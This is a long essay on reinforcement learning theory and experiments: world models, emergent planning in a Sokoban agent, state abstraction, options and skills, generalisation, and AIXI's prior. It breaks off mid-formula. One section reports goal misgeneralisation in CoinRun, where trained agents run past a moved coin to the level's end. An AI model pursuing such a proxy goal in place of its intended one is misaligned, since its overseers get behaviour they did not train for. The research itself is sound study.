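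To test which signals mattered, Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of Dreamer on 14 varied tasks. One version stopped errors in predicting reward and value from influencing the codes, and the other did the same for errors in reconstructing observations. They found that Dreamer's performance rests "predominantly on the unsupervised objective of its world model", meaning reconstruction. This is plausible because images carry much more information than rewards. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, whereas the reward is one number and in Minecraft is usually zero. However, the finding is specific to Dreamer's design, as MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess without reconstructing observations.

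Most of those 12,288 numbers may be useless to the agent, and learning to reconstruct them can make it focus on striking but irrelevant details. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), an announcement by a neuroscience and machine learning group, presents a variant called Dreamer-CDP that learns by predicting internal representations instead of reconstructing pixels. Earlier methods without reconstruction consistently performed worse on difficult benchmarks, but Dreamer-CDP closes this gap. The world model therefore seems to need a rich prediction target, which need not be the image itself.

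Dreamer 4, a later system, relies on prediction even more. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the system's world model gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled videos and needs only a small amount of data to learn what actions do. The agent then learns its tasks by reinforcement learning inside the model. Language models similarly learn from prediction first and reinforcement learning later.

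A world model that learns from prediction can still be of little use to an agent, and an agent can do well with a poor world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows both in a task where the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart. It compares TD-MPC2, whose training includes predicting reward and value, with LeWM, whose model learns only to predict the codes it computes from observations and is then used for planning. Each model predicted its codes several steps ahead, and the predictions were scored against the codes it computed from the real observations, with 100% for a perfect model.

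| Model | Input | Accuracy at 10 steps | Accuracy at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image, plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | Exact state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image, plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 lost almost all its prediction accuracy at 30 steps but almost none of its reward. When the researchers removed the parts that estimate reward and value and choose actions, and planned with TD-MPC2's predicted codes alone, versions trained on images did far worse at this task. The removed parts had evidently been compensating for a bad model. LeWM's predictions from images were much better, but swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, and small errors over that time spoiled its plans.

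The same researchers checked a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks and found no correlation between its reward on a task and the accuracy of its predictions there. A high score on one task is therefore poor evidence of an accurate model. This is consistent with the theorem about general agents, which requires competence at many long goals in the *same* environment.

### Planning in a model-free agent

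The best evidence that reward can teach an agent to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agent a reward of 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty for every step. They trained it with an actor-critic method, so it learned to get more reward and to predict its return. It never had to predict the next state of the board, and it had no search procedure.

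After a billion steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with built-in machinery for imagining future moves. Forcing the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level gave its network more time to compute, and this raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5%. The improvement suggests that the agent used the time to plan, since a fixed set of reactions should gain nothing from a delay.

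Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so they left open what happened inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a similar agent and examined its internal activity. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed something about the agent's future moves.

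The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the predictions of its future moves became steadily more accurate.

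Bush and colleagues then changed the plans to see whether the agent would follow them. In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations so that the network represented the long route. The agent took it in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. When they altered the planned route of a box, the agent followed the new plan in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans therefore influence what the agent does. They also appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from waiting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which retrained the 2019 agent, likewise found that this benefit emerged within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

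In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified part of the mechanism. They found that particular groups of units in the retrained network each represent movement in one direction. The weights between these units extend a route one square at a time in the direction a push would move the box, so they contain part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, leaving room for an alternative. When the researchers erased the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold routes, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They found the same kind of structure in four other networks trained separately.

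These results go further than the theorem about general agents, which shows that an agent's policy contains information about transitions but not that the agent plans with it. They also show that training every part of a network to get more reward need not lead to wishful thinking. The game calculates the reward from the real board, so a network that failed to detect a wall would only solve fewer levels. Ned's case is different because his reward depended on whether he noticed the spider.

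The network's design helped, however. Its internal activity is laid out like the board, and it updates every square from the neighbouring squares using the same weights. In Sokoban, a push has the same effect everywhere and affects only nearby squares, so the network can learn the effect once and apply it across the board. It also repeats its computation three times before each move and carries the result over to the next. Guez and colleagues tried a recurrent network without the spatial layout, which solved only 74% of levels. A simpler network of this kind gained nothing from extra time. A network modelled on a standard planning algorithm solved only 56%, so suiting the structure to the game helped more than building in a way of planning.

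Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Minecraft is a harder test than either game. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board and gets a reward for each box it places, while a Minecraft agent sees only its surroundings and may go thousands of steps without any reward. Hafner and colleagues trained Minecraft agents with IMPALA, the learning algorithm that Guez and colleagues had used for Sokoban, and these agents never found a diamond. They differed from Dreamer in their networks as well as their training signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting observations.

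## Why would a reward maximiser form abstractions?

Someone who explains how to get a diamond in Minecraft says to collect wood, build a table, make a pickaxe and dig. This explanation leaves out most of what is on the screen and covers hundreds of steps with a single verb. Reinforcement learning formalises the first shortcut as a state abstraction, which leaves out detail, and the second as an option, which groups many steps into one skill. It is harder to explain why maximising reward should lead an agent to use them, because an agent that keeps every detail and chooses every step separately can collect just as much reward.

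### Treating several states as one

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state *s* to an abstract state φ(*s*). The agent receives only φ(*s*), so it must behave the same way in all states that share an abstract state. Suppose a robot moves between 100 positions on a grid, and the walls are red in some episodes and green in others, giving 200 states. If the colour affects neither the robot's movements nor its rewards, merging each red state with the green state at the same position leaves 100 abstract states without reducing the reward the robot can earn.

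Kinds of abstraction differ in what two states must share before the agent may merge them. The table shows four kinds that Abel takes from a classification by Li and colleagues. Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so it lets the agent merge more states. In the table, an action's value is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards.

| What merged states must share | Does planning with the merged states find the best policy? |
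|---|---|
| The same rewards, and the same chances of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
| The same value for every action | Yes |
| The same best action, with the same value | Yes |
| The same best action | Not always |

The last kind can fail even though the merged description can still express the best policy. Suppose a squirrel at a fork can go left to an oak worth 10, or right to an oak worth 2, with a berry worth 1 on the way. At both oaks the best action is to forage. With a discount factor of 0.9, left is worth 9 and right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the squirrel merges the oaks and gives them equal weight, it plans with a single oak worth 6. Left now seems worth 5.4 and right 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the squirrel goes right. It needs to tell the oaks apart to work out the best policy, even though that policy, "left at the fork, forage at the oak", treats them the same.

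The robot on the grid earns the same return with a table of 200 entries as with a table of 100, because it behaves identically in both cases. The objective therefore doesn't favour the smaller table, which leaves out the irrelevant colour, over the larger one.

### What approximate merging costs

Few states in a realistic environment are exactly alike. In a randomly generated environment with 100 states, Abel found no two with identical action values, so exact merging saved nothing. He therefore also allows an agent to merge states whose action values differ by up to some small amount ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, he proves that the resulting policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most

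2ε / (1 − γ)²

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so the return can never exceed 10. Merging can introduce an error of 0.01 at every step, and the discounted errors add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 in the value of an action. An agent comparing two actions might overrate one by 0.1 and underrate the other by 0.1, so a single choice can lose 0.2. If the agent makes such a choice at every step, it loses at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in total.

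The guarantee gets much weaker as the agent becomes more far-sighted. With γ at 0.99 the return can reach 100, but the bound for the same ε is 200, which guarantees nothing. The agent would need to keep ε below 0.005 to get any guarantee.

The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses depend on the task. In Taxi, a standard test in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger, Abel could merge some states without loss by setting ε slightly above 0.02. With a slightly larger ε, the return collapsed. He attributes this to Taxi rewarding only the completed journey, so an agent that can no longer make one essential distinction gets nothing. In the random environment, where many policies are nearly as good as the best, the return declined gradually.

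To decide which states to merge, Abel's procedure first computed approximate action values for the whole task. An agent that already has those values hardly needs the abstraction. He makes the more general point that a good abstraction should be easy to find, make decisions faster and permit nearly optimal behaviour, and that achieving any two of these is trivial but achieving all three is difficult. Keeping every state separate is easy and loses nothing. Merging all states into one is easy and makes decisions very fast. Solving the task first, then merging states with the same best action, gives fast decisions and no loss. The value of the final policy measures only how close behaviour is to optimal, not how easy the abstraction was to find or how much it speeds up decisions.

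### Skills that last several steps

An option consists of a set *I* of states where it can start, a policy π to follow, and a function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A squirrel's option "go to the oak" might start anywhere on the ground, follow a path, and stop with probability 1 at the oak. The squirrel chooses an option, follows it until the option stops, and then chooses another.

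Options can't raise the highest achievable return. Every option is made of single actions, so an agent that chooses one action at a time can collect the same rewards. In an MDP it doesn't have to remember which option it would be following, because some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any other. Options can lower the highest achievable return if they replace the single actions. For example, a squirrel whose options all end at trees can't decide to stop at the stream on the way.

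Options can, however, save a lot of planning. Suppose a squirrel is on a fence, 50 steps from its nest, and gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with all values at 0 and repeatedly sweeps over the positions, recalculating each value from the previous values of the positions within reach. After one sweep, only the position next to the nest has a value above 0. After two sweeps, two positions do. The squirrel's own position only gets a value above 0 on the fiftieth sweep.

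With a post at every tenth position, the squirrel could also have the option "run to the next post". If the planner has a model of where the option ends and how long it takes, each sweep carries the value from one post to the next, and five sweeps bring it to the squirrel. The value there is about 0.61 with or without the option, given a discount factor of 0.99. Each position now has three choices to evaluate (step forward, step back or run) instead of two, so planning takes 5 × 50 × 3 = 750 evaluations instead of 50 × 50 × 2 = 5,000. These figures exclude the work of learning the option and its effects.

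Adding the wrong options can slow an agent down, because it has to evaluate and try each one. Abel describes experiments by Jong and colleagues in which options sometimes slowed learning, and replaying stored experience helped about as much as options did. He also proves that finding the set of options that minimises the number of sweeps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof assumes that the planner is given accurate models of the options.

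### When abstraction becomes necessary

The textbook problem is to maximise *V*(π), the expected return of a policy π, over all policies. An agent with unlimited memory, computation and experience needs neither state abstraction nor options to solve it, because it can treat every state separately and plan one action at a time. Abstraction can matter only when some limit changes this problem.

A limit on memory restricts the choice to policies that fit into *M* bits. Choosing one of four actions takes 2 bits, so a separate entry for each of the robot's 200 states takes 400 bits, while 100 entries take 200 bits. With *M* = 250, the robot has to use some entries for more than one state. A limit on computation allows the agent only *B* evaluations before it acts, and the agent maximises *V*(π_B), where π_B is the policy it has reached by then. With 1,000 evaluations, the planner on the fence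 can finish if it has the option, but completes only ten of the fifty sweeps without it. A limit on experience allows *N* steps of interaction, and the agent maximises the expected value of *V*(π_N), where π_N is the policy it has learned by then. Trying all four actions once in each state takes at least 800 steps if the robot distinguishes the two wall colours and 400 if it ignores them. If there were instead ten irrelevant features with two values each, it would take at least 409,600 steps if the robot distinguished them all, and still 400 if it ignored them.

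Only the memory limit makes some kind of sharing unavoidable. The other limits make abstraction valuable, but an agent could handle them in other ways. For example, a planner that updated the fence positions in order, starting next to the nest and using each new value immediately, would finish in a single sweep without any options.

Histories never recur, so an agent that has to act on them can learn from experience only if it treats some of them alike. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) studies abstractions that map histories to a manageable set of states. He shows that agents can perform optimally in a very wide range of environments if someone gives them suitable abstractions. He offers some ideas and foundations for learning the abstractions, but not a complete method.

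Silver and colleagues describe their agent as having limited memory and time, so these results support their claim that high reward requires abstraction in a complex world. But the return they ask the agent to maximise contains no term for memory or time, and the amount of abstraction an agent needs depends on how tight the limits are. Abel adds the assumption that simple laws underlie the world's complicated appearance. An agent that recovered some of these laws would have a small model, and could do more useful computation with it at each step. He calls this speculative, and suspects that successful agents without explicit abstractions would still abstract implicitly, which tests of how far they compress their experience might show.

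### Skills trained on reward alone

If reward were enough to produce options, one could produce them by giving an agent room for several and training everything to increase the return. Bacon and colleagues took this approach with the option-critic, a method Abel describes. A network learns the options' policies and stopping conditions together, with both adjusted to increase the return. The designer specifies no subgoals or extra rewards. The method sped up learning on several difficult tasks, including Atari games.

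*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods for learning options tend to fail in practice and often end up with degenerate options. An option might stop after every step, which makes it no different from a single action, or one option might take over the whole task. We would expect this from the argument about the highest achievable return. Both degenerate solutions can earn the maximum, so the return gives the agent no lasting reason to divide its behaviour into useful skills.

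Harb and colleagues responded by adding a deliberation cost, reasoning that options exist to spare an agent with limited computing power from constant decisions. Suppose the squirrel on the fence loses 0.01 of reward each time it chooses what to do next. Over the whole trip, it loses 0.50 if it chooses at every step and 0.05 if it runs from post to post. This penalty removes the incentive to stop after every step, but a single option that runs all the way to the nest loses only 0.01, so the penalty favours the other degenerate solution. It depends on how often the agent decides, not on whether the agent's skills would be useful for anything else.

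### Subtasks that respect the reward

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) give the agent subtasks that add a bonus to the original reward. Their example is a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, but each step in a patch between the start and the doorway gives a reward of -1. The best route goes around the patch and has a value of about 0.84.

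The doorway is an obvious subgoal, and many earlier methods would have taught the agent the shortest path to it, which crosses the patch. Planning with an option that followed this path took longer than planning with single actions alone, presumably because the option was hardly ever part of a good route. When the subtask was to reach the doorway while collecting as much reward as possible, the agent learned an option that went round the patch, and planning became much faster. The planner had accurate models of both options, so the difference in speed came from the options themselves.

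The bonus rewards the agent for stopping where some feature of the state is high. The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, and the weights change as it learns. For the subtask, it replaces the feature's current weight *w* with *w̄*, one of the highest it has had. If *x* is the strength of the feature in the state where the option stops, the bonus is

(*w̄* − *w*) *x*

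Suppose water adds 1 to a squirrel's estimate today but has added 6 in hot weather. The subtask then gives a bonus of 5 for stopping at the stream. A path past the owls is still a bad solution, because the subtask also counts the original reward along the way. The squirrel learns a good route to water before it needs one. If water always added the same amount, the option would be useless for planning, since the squirrel could learn the value of water once and keep it.

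After learning the option, the agent learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it brings, and plans with that model. Sutton and colleagues report that these models were much more likely to help planning than models of the options from three other methods, including the option-critic. The agent calculates the bonus from its own estimates, so the bonus gives it no new information about its task. But the designer has decided that the agent should prepare for situations in which a feature matters more than it does now, and that instruction is not part of the original return.

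The method also needs features to start with, which may come from an expert or from inside a neural network. Sutton's later proposal, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), makes creating features part of a continuous cycle. In a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the agent creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of achieving it, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of the solution, and plans with the model. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) adds that all parts of the agent keep learning throughout its life and that each learned weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns.

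OaK is still a research programme. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He lectured on the architecture at MIT in May 2026, and MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), described the subject as his vision for superintelligence. The design fits his earlier remark that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution, since reward remains the agent's only ultimate goal while four of the five steps in the cycle prepare the agent to plan.

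### Skills that emerge from prediction

Kobayashi and colleagues found skills without using reward. They built tasks in which an agent must visit coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls. In one version the agent moves on a grid, and in another it controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. They recorded expert agents solving these tasks, then trained networks to predict the next action, and to some extent the next observation, from what had happened so far. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the places the experts were heading to.

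The networks inferred the experts' destinations anyway. On the grid, a simple classifier could read the current destination from a network's internal activity, and it became more certain as the expert's movements gave more evidence. The researchers then learned one small adjustment to that activity for each destination. Applying an adjustment made the network go to the corresponding place, and applying several in turn solved longer tasks that required visiting destinations in orders absent from the training data.

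The researchers had so far used the true destinations to train and select the adjustments. They next trained a second network, a "metacontroller", to produce adjustments without any labels. During training, it received each recorded sequence in full, including the steps after the current one. It learned to hold one adjustment for many steps and then switch to another, and so discovered both the skills and where each one ends.

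The researchers introduced reward only after this stage. The agent learned to choose among adjustments instead of individual actions, and it solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Much of the difference comes from having fewer sequences to search. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, with four possible actions at each. There are 4³⁰ possible sequences of actions, about a billion billion. If the same task takes three skills in a row, each chosen from eight, there are only 8³ = 512 possible sequences.

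This is good evidence that prediction can supply options. But the experts in the recordings were already moving from one subgoal to the next, and the researchers had designed the tasks to have this structure. The networks recovered skills already present in the experts' behaviour. An agent that learned only from its own clumsy first attempts would have no such behaviour to predict.

### Who describes the task?

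An MDP begins with states and actions that somebody has chosen. George Konidaris, a roboticist whose work Abel draws on, argues that a generally intelligent agent must choose them for itself. Its sensors and muscles must be adequate for everything it does, so they are far too rich for any single task. A robot that can cook and play chess might have a camera with a million pixels and dozens of motors, but chess needs only the contents of 64 squares and a list of legal moves. AlphaZero's designers gave it that description. Konidaris holds that general intelligence requires "the ability to form task-specific abstract representations".

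His work with colleagues also suggests how an agent could build such a description. The states an agent needs depend on its skills. If a robot can pick up a cup and pour from it, it must know whether the cup is within reach and whether it is holding the cup, because these facts determine which skill it can start. The cup's colour doesn't affect either skill. Konidaris and colleagues construct abstract states from the conditions under which skills start and stop. A plan is workable if each skill always ends somewhere the next one can begin. They prove that the agent can carry out every plan in the resulting description, and it can use ordinary planning software to find one, even if the underlying world is continuous.

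The argument again depends on the agent having limited computing power. With unlimited computing power, an agent could play chess by planning over pixels and motor commands. No real robot could do this, so Konidaris's requirement is convincing for real agents, although the definition of reward maximisation doesn't imply it.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and propose that an agent's states come from its goals. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat all routes there as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues define a "telic state" as a class of probability distributions over possible experiences that are equally good for the agent's current goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh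 century, who held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

They object that reinforcement learning treats states as neutral descriptions that exist before any reward. This is true of the textbook MDP but not of state abstraction. Every kind of merging in the table above depends on the reward. If the robot on the grid received a bonus for reaching a green wall, it could no longer ignore the colour. So the standard theory can already represent how goals influence which states an agent tells apart.

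Telic states also group whole courses of experience rather than momentary situations. They identify which routes are equally good, but to follow a route the walker still has to know which corner they have reached. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and set aside how it acquires one. Their proposal explains why a change of goal should change an agent's categories, but not how an agent finds useful categories in a world it doesn't yet know.

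### Does reward get in the way of combining skills?

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that maximising reward hinders abstraction. A value combines how likely a reward is, how large it is and how long it takes to arrive into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a skill that is certain to earn a reward of 1 at its third step has a value of 0.81, and so does a skill with an 81% chance of earning it at the first step. If an owl stops the agent after two steps, the first skill always fails, while the second still works 81% of the time. An agent that has stored only the value 0.81 for each skill can't tell which one to use.

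They propose instead to store a table for each skill, with the probability that the skill ends in each place at each time, and whether it ends in success or in breaking a rule. These tables are easy to combine. If a squirrel reaches the oak after 3 steps with probability 0.8, and can get from there to its nest in 4 steps with probability 0.5, it completes the whole trip in 7 steps with probability 0.4. The agent can then plan by searching over sequences of skills. In one of their examples, it has to complete a three-part job ten times to earn $10. Searching over the three parts separately means considering 3³⁰ sequences, about 200 trillion. Adding a skill for the whole job shortens the plan to ten choices among four skills, which leaves only about a million sequences.

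Agents that maximise reward can store more than values, which combine badly on their own. Precup and Sutton's standard model of an option records the expected reward along the way and the discounted probability of ending in each state. Suppose going to the oak brings a reward of 2 on the way, the discounted probability of arriving is 0.7, and the next option is worth 10 from there. The two options together are worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. Sutton and colleagues plan with models of this kind. These models can't distinguish a late arrival from an unlikely one, so Ringstrom and Schrater have a point where exact timing matters. An agent can keep track of timing by including a clock in the state or by recording times separately.

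Rewards can also help to combine skills. Abel describes the "option keyboard" of Barreto and colleagues, in which an agent first learns options for several rewards. It can then quickly produce an option for any weighted sum of those rewards, much as a pianist combines notes into a chord. This works only for weighted sums, but Ringstrom and Schrater's tasks include rules such as fetching a key before anything else.

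Their alternative is also closer to reward maximisation than its description as "reward-free" suggests. The agent chooses actions to maximise the probability κ of reaching its goal without breaking a rule:

κ(*x*) = max over *a* of [ *f*₁(*x*, *a*) + *f*₂(*x*, *a*) × expected κ(*x*′) ]

Here *f*₁ is the probability of succeeding at this step, *f*₂ is the probability that the task continues, and *x*′ is the next state. This is the usual equation for an optimal value, with *f*₁ as the reward and *f*₂ in place of the discount factor. The innovations are the detailed record of how each skill ends and a rule that prefers the fastest of equally reliable policies.

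Ringstrom and Schrater accept that maximising reward could in principle lead an agent to develop such records, as the reward-is-enough hypothesis would predict. They doubt that current networks will develop them this way, and recommend making the records an explicit target of training. Their own method still depends on a good choice of skills. In a deterministic world, having one skill for every possible destination is enough to find a solution, but searching through the combinations of skills can take exponentially long. They leave the choice of a smaller set to future work.

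## Where does generalisation come from?

A robot that ignores wall colour needs less memory than one that keeps separate entries for red and green walls. It can also use what it has already learned when it first meets a blue wall. The other robot has no entry for blue, and its past rewards can't supply one, because none of them came from a place with blue walls. In a large world, every agent often meets new situations, and its return depends on how it extends past experience to them.

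### One stream or many tasks?

Researchers usually define generalisation as transferring the solution of one problem to another. A program that learned to recognise objects in photographs might have to recognise them in paintings. Silver and colleagues propose to understand it instead as collecting reward in one continuing stream of experience, in a single complex environment. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day. It may also get injured, live through a drought or face an invasive species. Its life has no separate, labelled tasks, and what it meets next depends partly on what it does. To keep eating, it has to apply what it learned in past states to future ones.

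Sutton defended this view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel had asked about MuZero, which needs a separate training run for each game. Sutton answered that a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari games are different states rather than different tasks, so the transfer that matters is between states.

The usual alternative is a family of tasks, some of which the agent never sees in training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe such a family as a contextual MDP, in which one part of the state, the context, stays the same throughout an episode while the rest changes from step to step. In a video game, the context might be the layout of the level and the rest might be the player's position. The agent trains in a limited set of contexts but is scored on its expected return over all contexts.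 In their experiments with Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games, agents train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on the full range of levels.

With a family of tasks, the formalism can represent generalisation as the return in contexts that the agent never trained on. A single MDP has no such quantity, because its optimal policy is optimal in every state, familiar or not. In the stream, generalisation is only one contribution to the return. An animal that gathers 80 units of fruit from familiar trees and 20 from new ones gets the same return as one that gathers all 100 from familiar trees. The stream is more realistic, because no designer has to decide which changes count as a new task, but it makes generalisation harder to measure.

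An agent with room to store the right action for every possible history would never need to generalise. Silver and colleagues argue that no real agent has that much room. An early human born in the Arctic might have had to deal with polar bears and build with ice, while one born in Africa might have had to deal with lions and build with mud. Far more knowledge might turn out to be useful than one brain can hold, so the agent has to learn what its own life requires. This is a good argument that high reward requires generalisation in a rich world, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes to generalise well.

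### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring generalisation. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle kills the player, and the only reward is for reaching the coin. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want. With enough training levels and training time, agents learn to play nearly optimally on all levels, including ones they haven't seen.

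However, because the coin is always at the right end, an agent that follows the rule "get the coin" does the same things and receives the same rewards in every level as one that follows the rule "go right". No number of levels of this kind can separate the two rules. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end, and then separated the rules by testing the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

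Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Turner described the same case, in which training equally favours everything that always accompanies reward.

In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. The agent's critic, which predicts the return, had learned a different rule. It gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its predictions. Because the actor and the critic had trained on the same episodes, Langosco and colleagues attributed the difference to different inductive biases.

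They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the design of the network and the way it learns.

In CoinRun, a player who always runs right often hits a displaced coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin at all, so its success rate does not show partial understanding of the task.

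More varied training greatly reduces the problem, as Langosco and colleagues found when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If an agent that always goes right hits a displaced coin half the time, it misses the coin in 1% of training levels, so with a reward of 10 per coin it averages about 9.9 per level instead of 10. This small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. A loss of reward was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner. As the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

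*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the training coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then learned to find coins anywhere. The rewards still did not determine which rule it learned, because the rule "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have earned just as much. This time the learner's bias happened to favour the rule the designers wanted.

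### Would a longer stream correct the mistake?

Someone who defines generalisation by a single stream of experience can object that these tests are unfair, because the agents had stopped learning by the time the coin moved. If they had kept learning, running to the end of the level would have brought no reward, and they would sooner or later have learned to look for the coin. The objection is right about this eventual learning, but an agent also has to act the first time the coin is elsewhere, before it can learn from reward that its rule is wrong. Something other than the reward has to produce that first response, which the reward then scores.

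An agent's first response to a situation matters more when situations rarely recur. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, earns 1 for each correct one, and needs only one mistake to learn the right response to a situation. If it meets 100 kinds of situation 100 times each, it loses at most 100 units of reward to bad first responses, or 1% of the maximum. If it meets 5,000 kinds twice each, it can lose half. In a richer environment, more of the return depends on responses that the agent has not yet had a chance to learn from reward. Some mistakes, such as eating a poisonous berry, can also kill the agent before it learns from them.

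A better defence is that a long stream can teach an agent *how* to generalise. After several games in which objects mattered and positions did not, an agent might look for the object in the next game too. The recurrent network that learned to switch levers shows that training can produce this kind of learning. But when the agent applies that lesson to a new case, it is generalising again. Ten games in which objects mattered fit the rule "objects matter in games" and the rule "objects matter everywhere" equally well. Longer experience can make the agent's original bias less important but can't replace that bias.

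### AIXI, a reward maximiser with an explicit prior

In most learners the bias is spread over the network and the training method, where it is hard to see. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has it in a single formula. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe AIXI as a Bayesian agent that starts by considering, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate. It combines their predictions into a weighted mixture:

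ξ(*e* | *a*) = sum over all environments ν of *w*(ν) × ν(*e* | *a*)

Here ν(*e* | *a*) is the probability that environment ν responds to the actions *a* with the observations and rewards *e*. The weight *w*(ν) is the environment's prior probability, and the standard choice is

*w*(ν) = 2^(−*K*(ν))

where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to the mixture. As it gains experience, environments that predicted something else lose their weight to those that predicted correctly.

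Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring all other programs, that a game rewarding the player for reaching the right end takes a 100-bit program, and one rewarding the player for touching the coin takes a 105-bit program. AIXI initially assigns the first game 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of the second. While the coin is at the right end, both programs predict the same rewards, so the ratio is still 32 to 1 after a million levels. When the coin first appears on the left, AIXI assigns a 97% probability to the reward being at the right end. If it can only go one way, it goes right. One run without a reward then rules out the first program, and from then on AIXI goes for the coin.

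If the program for the coin game had been the shorter one, AIXI would have been right on its first attempt. AIXI maximises expected reward in both cases, so the difference in how it generalises comes entirely from the prior.

AIXI has one advantage over the agents in the experiments, because it takes the remaining 3% into account. If the coin lay near its path to the right end, AIXI would make a small detour to pick it up.

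The preference for simple programs has a strong justification when the task is only to predict. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced this prior, used it to predict sequences of bits. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length depends on the programming language, but because one can translate between languages, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. If the same were true of actions, the choice of prior would hardly matter to a long-lived agent.

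### How a bad prior ruins AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that it is not true of actions. In their main example, which they call the dogmatic prior, AIXI is afraid to try anything new. Take a squirrel that always forages at the same poor oak, and scale all values so that 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst. Now imagine a "hell" environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture as long as the squirrel keeps to this oak, but gives no reward ever again once it does anything else. The new prior is

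½ × hell + (ε/2) × ordinary mixture

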